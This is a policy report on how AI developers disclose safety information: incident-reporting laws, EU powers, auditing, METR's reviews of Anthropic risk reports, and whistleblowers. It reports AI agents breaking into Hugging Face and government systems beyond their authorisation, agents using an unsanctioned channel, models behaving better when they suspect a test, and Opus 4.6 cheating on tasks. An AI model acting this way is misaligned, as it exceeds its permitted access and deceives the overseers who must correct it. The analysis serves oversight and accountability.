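The attack on Hugging Face did not have to go through this reporting system. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that state officials considered it below SB 53's threshold. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury.
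- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one event.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Published accounts of the attack describe stolen access and a great deal of disruption, but no injuries. Only the fourth category comes close to covering it. That category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. It is less clear whether the agents' use of an unsanctioned message board counted as deceiving OpenAI, and how much their behaviour raised the risk of a catastrophe. The developer decides whether to file a report,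 so it answers these questions first.

It is also unclear when the 15-day deadline starts. A January 2026 legal note on Mondaq lists "discover" among the act's undefined terms. If the Hugging Face attack had qualified, the 15 days might have started as early as May, when one OpenAI team saw the first signs, or in July, depending on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

Wiener told Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, that the state should have kept his original approach. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Later disclosures of unauthorised access by models from Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the act.

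OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported its proposal that developers monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack and doesn't depend on anyone getting hurt. But the proposal that Engadget quotes concerns monitoring, so the state would also need to require developers to report what they find.

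Bonta based his lawsuit on older, more general laws. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges in part that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, so its public assurances have become evidence. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on the claims. Other developers may decide to describe their safeguards more accurately or to say less about them.

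### Notifying governments whose systems a model enters

Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. In this case the government was a possible victim, and a victim needs different information than a regulator does. It has to know quickly which system the models entered, what they copied and whether they could return, so that staff can close the gap and warn the people whose data the system held.

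SB 53 would not have ensured this. Reports under the act normally go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The act mentions neither foreign governments nor the owner of the affected system. The 24-hour rule could require a report to another authority, but only for a critical safety incident that puts life or safety in imminent danger.

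OpenAI's spokesperson said in October that the company had notified affected organisations. An agreed deadline for notification would matter because a developer has reasons to finish its own investigation first, and an agency can't protect a system if it doesn't know an agent has entered it. Anthropic took three or four days to notify the three organisations it identified in July, which suggests that a short deadline is workable, at least when the developer knows whom to notify.

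Other US laws fill some of the gaps. CNA notes that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states also require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. Because these rules depend on the effect on investors or personal data, an agent that broke into a test server and copied nothing personal might trigger neither, even if it escaped in an alarming way.

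### The "trust but verify" argument

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts who produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 broadly follows.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the idea into practice. It starts from the dilemma that lawmakers who act early may fix bad rules in place for a fast-changing technology, but serious harm may occur if they wait for proof. A disclosure law addresses this by producing evidence for later laws. Because companies know most about their models, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and explain why they think these work, and public bodies then check the claims.

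*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also concludes that regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The argument depends on checking what companies disclose, and SB 53 is weaker on checking than on disclosure. The act gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the evidence behind a summary, question a company's staff or test a model. A company's framework must explain how it uses outside assessors, but the company doesn't have to hire any. SB 1047 would have required it to. If a summary looks wrong, the main remedy is an investigation by the Attorney General, who needs some reason to start one.

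Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They leave several practical questions to the state, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

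The careers of the guide's contributors also show how few people have the relevant expertise. After working on it, one of its writers joined the Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group went to OpenAI. Such moves can bring knowledge into government, but they also mean that the regulator and the companies recruit from the same small group of people.

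### What the EU's AI Office receives and can demand

The European Union does more of the checking itself. Under its AI Act, a company that supplies a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including how it tested the model and the results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Separate rules cover what the company must tell businesses that build on the model.

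Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the law. Signatories to its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a full report on each model with systemic risk. The public may get a summary of the report. The chapter also sets deadlines for a first report on an incident, such as two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Hugging Face attack resembles a five-day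 incident more than anything on California's list, although it is less clear how the Code treats models still in internal tests.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has had three main powers:

- Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether a company complies.
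- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
- Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the fine could reach $600 million, compared with $1 million for each violation in California.

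The Commission's use of these powers is harder to establish. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), written three months after the powers took effect, describes them but cites no case of their use. Officials need not announce requests for documents, so they may have made some. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

### A public taxonomy of judgement calls

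Martino Lena argues that even full access would leave out something important, because companies make many testing choices that science alone can't settle, and the Code gives them considerable freedom to decide which to explain. Her first example comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task.

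How testers count refusals can greatly change a result. The invented model with 90 refusals, which earlier scored either 8% or 80%, would score 98% under OpenAI's rule. That rule is cautious, since it is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss one. But it reflects a preference for one kind of error over the other, which a reader could easily mistake for a technical detail.

In her second example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, because it regarded the model's underlying alignment (how well its aims match what its makers intend) as the main safeguard. More testing might show how much monitoring had weakened, but not how much weakening is acceptable.

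The third concerns access. Anthropic did not let the British government's AI testing body examine its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and days later it committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but objects that regulators shouldn't have to rely on that.

At present, each company decides which of these choices need justifying and how to justify them. She proposes that the AI Office publish and maintain a list of the steps in a model's life at which such choices arise. Each company would record what it decided at each step, and on what principle. The Office would not prescribe the right answer, but it could see which companies made the same choice and which regularly differed from the rest, and then ask why.

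The proposal would make comparison much easier, and a first version could draw on documents that companies have already published. But busy staff could fill in a taxonomy as carelessly as other documentation. The list would also need regular revision, because new training or testing methods may involve choices it doesn't cover. The Office would get the most from it by demanding the evidence behind a few surprising answers.

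### Executive Order 14409

The US federal government has chosen to get early access to AI models while explaining little to the public. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. By early August, when the framework was due, the White House had said it would keep the framework secret.

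De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy who criticises the arrangement, agrees there are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A model that can find weaknesses in software is useful for both defence and attack. If the government published its tests, attackers could learn which abilities worry it, and companies could train models to pass them. For decades, governments have reviewed other technologies with military uses before their release.

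She objects to how much the White House keeps secret. American export controls on encryption and computer hardware have long relied on public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, so companies could tell whether the rules applied to them while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She wants the same division for AI, with officials publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review and keeping the test questions secret.

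The order also leaves unclear when the 30 days for review begin, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. De Mooy proposes that a model should go ahead by default when the period ends, unless officials identify a legal power to restrict it and give written reasons. Under this proposal, companies could appeal, and the public would learn how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, but not the technical findings.

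Participation is voluntary, because a president can't create new legal duties for companies without authority from Congress. In practice, companies may find it hard to refuse. During the eight weeks after the order, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages over two weeks. About 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models, and the government had not published how it chose them. Businesses that relied on Anthropic's models lost access to them without warning and had no published rule to help them predict when it would return.

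Secrecy also prevents the kind of learning between developers that happened in July, when OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. If federal testers find a similar weakness under a classified process, other developers will learn of it only if officials tell them. Days after the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that assesses AI models, to stop publishing its reports.

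Alternatives proposed in Congress include the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency, independent audits and security tests, and the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Under SB 53, California can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own.

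### New York's RAISE Act

New York has followed California's approach with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as building on SB 53. Assembly member Alex Bores wrote it, and the legislature passed it in 2025. Under the terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it that December, large developers must publish safety plans and report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

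WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register with the state starting in November, before the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies that know far more than it does about their own risks.

A 72-hour deadline gives officials a better chance of limiting the damage than a 15-day one, but the information they receive is less reliable. OpenAI had to correct and add to its first announcement in July several times, and a report written three days after a discovery would probably need similar changes. SB 53 lets developers amend an incident report, which makes it less risky for them to submit an early, incomplete one. Neither deadline helps if the event falls outside the law's definition of an incident.

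Illinois went further in 2026 and made developers hire outside auditors.

### Whether agencies can process what they receive

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but according to the Mondaq note published on 29 January, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was offering contact details in the meantime. The office now runs a confidential portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risk, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. Judging the submissions is much harder than setting up the portal, because the office mostly deals with emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes, and assessing a developer's summary of how its model might escape human control takes different skills.

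The act requires little of the office once a report arrives. Staff must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public, but the act sets no deadline and does not require a response. Staff may share reports on internal use only with people who have a specific need to know. This protects secrets, but it makes experts elsewhere in the state government less likely to notice a problem.

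The Attorney General's office has shown that a public body can use this kind of information. It sued less than four months after OpenAI first admitted its part in the attack, and the complaint relies partly on what the company had told the state. Like the federal regulators who used the pollution data, the office had a specific legal question and the power to act on the answer. Four months is reasonably fast for a lawsuit but slow compared with AI development. Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, called in September for the companies to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify, because they expected the technology to move faster than governments.

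From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details combined and anonymised. If the first report covers few or no incidents, readers will have trouble telling whether the year was safe or the definition of an incident was too narrow. The state could help by also publishing the number of reports it received that fell below the threshold.

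## What outside evaluators and auditors need to see

Officials who receive a developer's safety documents mostly read what the developer has written about itself. To check these claims, they need people with technical skill and access to things the developer keeps private, such as the model without its safeguards, the records of its tests and the staff who ran them. Outside evaluators can supply the skill, but the developer usually decides what they see.

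### Why a published report needs an outside check

A careful reader can find gaps and contradictions in a model report, but can't tell from the text whether the company ran its tests as described, left out a worrying result or misread its own data. The California Report, referring to the tobacco industry, warns that "companies can distort public understanding despite available evidence". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes this warning in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) and argues that, without a strong requirement for outside verification, California may end up enforcing SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

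Honest companies face a similar problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential, and that most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. A company therefore can't publish enough to prove its case, even a sound one. Other industries deal with this by letting independent auditors read private records and publish an opinion that outsiders can rely on.

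Outside review can also uncover misunderstandings among a company's own staff. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and METR reviewed it. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong commentary, quotes Anthropic acknowledging that METR's questions had exposed "internal miscommunications". Staff had misunderstood whether the company's training might stop a model's written reasoning from revealing harmful aims. Anthropic added that the work with METR had sped up some changes in its practices.

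### Four levels of access

The kinds of access that let evaluators do more are also riskier for developers to grant. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what evaluators may need and why developers may want to withhold it. Most of the items fall into four levels.

| Access | Claims an evaluator can check | What the developer risks |
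|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Benchmark scores, refusals, ordinary behaviour | Little, if the model is already on sale |
| Querying it without safeguards | What the model can do at most, and how much the safeguards reduce that | Harmful answers, and damage to its reputation if they leak |
| Inspecting weights and internals | Whether a dangerous ability is gone or only hidden | Theft of the model, and loss of trade secrets |
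| Reading training data, logs and staff records | Whether the tests happened as described, and how the company reached its decision | Copyright claims, breaches of privacy, and loss of trade secrets |

Even at the first level, evaluators need to know which version of the model they are testing, because a company could submit a cautious version and sell a more obliging one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary code that identifies it without revealing how it works. Evaluators may also ask for the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which let them measure its average performance with far fewer repeated runs. Developers have reason to refuse, since outsiders can use the same probabilities to infer parts of the model's design.

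Evaluators need the second level to estimate the worst a model could do. OpenAI's tests of o3 showed how much refusals can hide. With both versions, an evaluator can also measure how much the safeguards contribute. The developer has to trust the evaluator to keep the unrestricted version secure. It may also be reluctant to explain how its safeguards work, because an attacker could use the explanation to get around them.

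At the third level, the evaluator can read or change the model's weights and observe its activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. The evaluator can then search automatically for prompts that defeat the safeguards, or train the model further to see which suppressed behaviors return. Bucknall and colleagues say the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A thief who copied the weights could use the model without any of the company's filters.

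The fourth level covers the company as well as the model. Bucknall and colleagues recall that GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. The feat is less impressive if the training data contained many animal drawings in TikZ, which only someone with access to the data could check. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their data private, and secrecy can also help them defend against copyright claims.

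Logs and staff records matter because some claims are about people's decisions. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from accounting. An audit checks a business's statements and records, while assurance also examines the processes that produced them, for example by interviewing employees and reviewing quality controls. Kim and colleagues tried an assurance process on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help. They saw early signs that it was usable and effective at finding problems specific to each system, but the evidence is limited to these two cases and six expert interviews.

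Not every evaluator needs all four levels. An evaluator checking that the product refuses a certain request only needs to query it, and one checking whether staff objected to a release needs interviews and records but not the weights. Developers can also limit the risk without refusing access. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of the audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise information that the company can't share directly.

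### What testing outputs alone can miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the general argument for deeper access. Until then, most outside audits of leading models had been "black-box", meaning that the auditors could only send inputs and read outputs. The paper argues that access to the weights and activations allows stronger attacks and closer study of how a model works, and that documents, code and internal test results help auditors decide what to look for.

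Che and colleagues tested part of this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They attacked models that had undergone unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove harmful knowledge, with five methods that changed only the input and six that tampered with the weights or activations. The success of the tampering attacks helped predict how well new input attacks would work, and these estimates were usually more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it. Sixteen steps of further training could undo even the best unlearning methods, so a tester who used only prompts might have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

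This evidence applies most directly to open-weight models, which anyone can train further. Customers of a closed model normally can't access its weights, so an evaluator who modifies them measures a danger that might arise only after a theft or leak. The experiments also don't show how often black-box tests of commercial models have missed a serious problem.

Evaluators also have reason to look beyond a model's outputs when the model can recognise a test. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed most with the company about how sensitive its alignment assessment was. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and the model may have behaved better because it suspected a test. METR wanted Anthropic to investigate this possibility more deeply.

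Outsiders can find a good deal without access to a model's internals by testing its outputs with their own tasks. METR counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it used different equipment and checks for the two models. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught.

### Who chooses, pays and can block publication

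A company's own auditors can see almost everything, but they have a conflict of interest because they work for the company. Outside auditors avoid that conflict but may lack access to critical information, as Kim and colleagues note. Many developers have not committed even to internal audits. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of 12 safety frameworks a score of zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

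As many early "external" audits showed, an outsider isn't independent if the developer chooses, pays and directs it. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant access to non-public information mostly through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They recommend several safeguards:

- Auditors should have to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit.
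- Standard terms of engagement should stop a company from shopping around for a favourable auditor.
- People who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, should have to wait before starting the new work.
- The industry should look urgently for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they judge.

Brundage and colleagues also want an official body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US board that supervises the auditors of listed companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from the growth of auditing and also have experience of its problems.

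METR avoids one of these conflicts by taking no payment for its risk assessments. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. Relying on companies for access is a weaker kind of dependence than relying on them for payment, but METR still can't review a company that stops cooperating.

The terms of METR's work for Anthropic show how much control a developer can keep over publication. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, so Anthropic examined each 2026 review before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR could tell readers if Anthropic had removed any. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. But it let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, which made the veto harder to use because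 outsiders would have noticed if no review appeared. METR wants future agreements to give the company only the right to redact.

A review's scope is a less obvious limit, since the reviewer of a company's report starts from the claims the company chose to make. METR's second review of 2026 covered only the section of Anthropic's report about automated research. It did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so it gives no support to Anthropic's conclusions on those subjects.

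To help readers interpret these differences, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Only at the fourth could they rule out significant deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues don't think the third or fourth level is feasible yet. Auditors today could therefore miss a determined attempt to mislead them.

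### Hiding the test from the developer

Evaluators also have reasons to keep their test questions secret. A developer that sees the questions may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and questions about cyberattacks or weapons may themselves be dangerous. But an evaluator who uses a developer's online service has to send every question to the developer's computers.

Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *P* be the information that one side wants to keep private and *R* the information that it requires from the other, with the subscript D for the developer and E for the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if either of these overlaps contains anything:

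*P*<sub>D</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> (things the developer wants to hide and the evaluator needs)

*P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>D</sub> (things the evaluator wants to hide and the developer needs)

When the developer and the evaluator both have secrets to protect, each may need to see what the other wants to withhold. For example, an evaluator may need the weights to run a secret test on its own machines, while the developer wants to see the questions behind a bad score so that it can fix the fault or dispute the marking. Bucknall and colleagues found that most work on access has dealt with the developer's secrets and neglected the evaluator's. Contracts and promises not to keep logs help, but the evaluator can't confirm that the company has honoured them. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, tried o3 only on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back the fully private one.

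Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report a technical alternative that they tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model. It uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The developer provides a mock version of the model, and the evaluator uses it to write and debug the test.
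2. One side rents the enclave. Both sides check a signed record of the software running on it against the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted. Code runs only if both sides approve it. If one side hides part of its code, that part may use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall scores and shuts down.

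Working with the non-profits AVERI and MLCommons, the team ran private questions from MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark. With Singapore's AI safety institute, it ran a private set of prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time one organisation's closed, advanced model was tested on another's closed benchmark under such protection. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the British government's AI testing body, used GPT-2, an old public model, and five sample questions.

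The evaluators still had to trust the chip makers not to help Google break the encryption and see their questions, because Google owned both the model and the cloud service that hosted the test. That is more reasonable than trusting a company to ignore questions on its own servers, but it doesn't prove that the questions stayed secret. The arrangement also suits a fixed benchmark better than open-ended probing, because an evaluator who receives only overall scores can't follow up an odd answer. Evaluators would need a separate check that the uploaded weights are the ones customers use. Most of the team work for Google or OpenMined, which makes the software, so a trial by a group with no stake in the method would be useful.

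### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed three risk documents from Anthropic, each time with access to evidence the public could not see. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first, and two followed in 2026.

| Review | What METR saw beyond the public version | Redactions | METR's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, staff interviews | Small, and justified on balance | Agreed that the risk was very low |
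| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages, all reasonable, though part of one could have been public | Agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak |
| Section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal review, some monitoring results, survey questions and details of follow-ups | None for METR to assess | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the published evidence inadequate |

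METR asked four questions about redactions: what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had balanced them fairly against the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic had removed four of the five passages to protect intellectual property, although one was only commercially sensitive. METR thought the fifth, removed for public safety, also concerned the company's operational security. In the earlier pilot, METR had persuaded Anthropic to add a summary of some redacted facts about how its models differed. METR considered these facts the only redacted material that mattered to its assessment, and relied partly on the hidden details when it agreed that the report's conclusion also covered Opus 4.1. Readers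 knew what kind of information was missing but had to trust METR's account of what it showed.

Private answers eased some concerns and raised others. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for signs that they rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had then checked those tasks and found that they looked no more worrying than the rest. METR reduced the severity of its objection. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

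The third review is the most instructive because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument for it. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of its tests of the model's autonomy were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

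METR explains in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the lowest answer staff could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The results would have looked the same whether all 16 people had put the chance at 1% or at 45%. The survey's title and introduction revealed that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold. A heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have nudged people towards a low answer.

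Five people gave higher answers at first. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which nobody could have discovered by reading the published report. METR (2026) called this a miscount because Anthropic had treated a missing answer as a "no". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

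METR also objected to the inference that a model poses low risk if it can't fully automate research. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. Anthropic needed to show that the model wouldn't speed up research that much, as well as that it couldn't fully automate it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, as did months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. An evaluator reviewing a new model before release couldn't rely on evidence from public use.

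METR published two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the miscount. It recommends the original, which describes the report as METR received it. The earlier sabotage review also has two versions. METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones from the second version after Anthropic revised its report. Readers can compare the two versions to see what the review changed.

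### Audits and embedded evaluators in 2026

These reviews happened because Anthropic agreed to them. In 2026, companies and governments announced several arrangements that could make outside checks more regular, but only one is a legal requirement.

| Arrangement | Is it binding? | Has anyone carried it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports under Anthropic's scaling policy | Only as company policy | Anthropic published reports in February and August, and METR reviewed one section of the first |
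| Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | No, both companies made public pledges | The companies made the pledges in September, and a pledge is not yet an evaluation |
| External auditor under the White House accord | No, the accord is voluntary | Six companies signed on 29 September |
| Annual outside audits under Illinois' SB 315 | Yes | No, the audits start in 2028 |

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026 to include regular Risk Reports. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, can demand an outside audit of these reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) both noted that the trust had not asked for one for the August report. An audit would have been timely because, according to The Next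 Web, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that its clearest tests no longer registered gains in ability. This is close to the situation METR had warned about in May. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. A company can change its own policy like this whenever it wants, which limits how far outsiders can depend on the policy.

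In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that month to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could follow decisions as staff make them, including decisions about internal use, instead of reconstructing them later from documents. But evaluators who share an office with the staff they judge may become reluctant to criticise them. The pledges' value will depend on terms like those in METR's agreements, above all on who picks the evaluators and whether the company can stop them from publishing.

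Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that appointed a friendly auditor with little access might still be able to claim it had kept its word.

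Illinois' SB 315, by contrast, will require developers to hire an auditor. California's SB 53, which Singer and colleagues describe as the inspiration for the Illinois framework, has no such requirement. The two-year wait gives auditors time to recruit staff and agree on standards. Brundage and colleagues worry that without high standards, auditing could become a formality. Annual audits may also be too infrequent, because a company can change its model, software and safeguards within days. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. They also recommend new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, with automated monitoring in between.

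### Whistleblowers

All these arrangements depend on evaluators having access, by agreement or by law. Employees already have it, and may know about discarded results or overruled objections that no outsider would think to ask about. Whistleblower protection therefore provides a check even on companies that refuse every audit.

California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who take serious concerns to the authorities. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and to keep the person who used it informed about the investigation. The internal channel lets willing managers fix a problem quickly, and the Attorney General can act if managers don't fix it.

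Outside evaluators can also make some use of whistleblowing as a check. During the pilot review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or the documents behind it. The question was sensible, but Anthropic could answer only for complaints it knew about, which might not include those made directly to the state.

Whistleblowers can't replace auditors. An employee sees only part of a company, may misunderstand it, and takes a personal risk by speaking up even with legal protection, so silence from staff is weak evidence that all is well. Outside evaluators may have less protection than the people they interview, because SB 53's whistleblower rules cover a developer's employees, and an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement probably can't rely on them. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for evaluators who act in good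 faith and follow established good practice.

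## What customers, users, investors and civil society need to know

METR could interview Anthropic's staff and read its unredacted report before giving an opinion. A hospital that wants AI to summarise patient notes can rarely do either. It has to choose a product based on what developers publish, what their sales staff will tell it and what it learns from its own trial. Investors and campaign groups usually have even less information.

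Each of these groups has a different decision to make. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should publish reports to help readers make decisions, and so should first work out who those readers are. A business must decide whether to build on a model and what to let it do. Someone using a chatbot must decide whether to rely on an answer. Investors choose where to put their money, and an author may have to decide whether to sue a developer.

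### From a model's score to a working system

A benchmark score describes a model under test conditions, but customers use a system that also includes instructions, documents it can look up, filters and the people who act on its answers. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the business software company Red Hat, compares the model to a car engine, which can't go anywhere without wheels and steering.

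The documents, instructions and filters in a product can each change how well its model performs. A model that summarises news articles well may misread clinical notes full of abbreviations. A filter that blocks talk of drugs or self-harm could remove lines a doctor needs. A model with ordinary scores may still do one narrow job reliably if it has good instructions and the right documents. Benchmark scores can help a customer make a shortlist, but they are weak evidence about the finished product.

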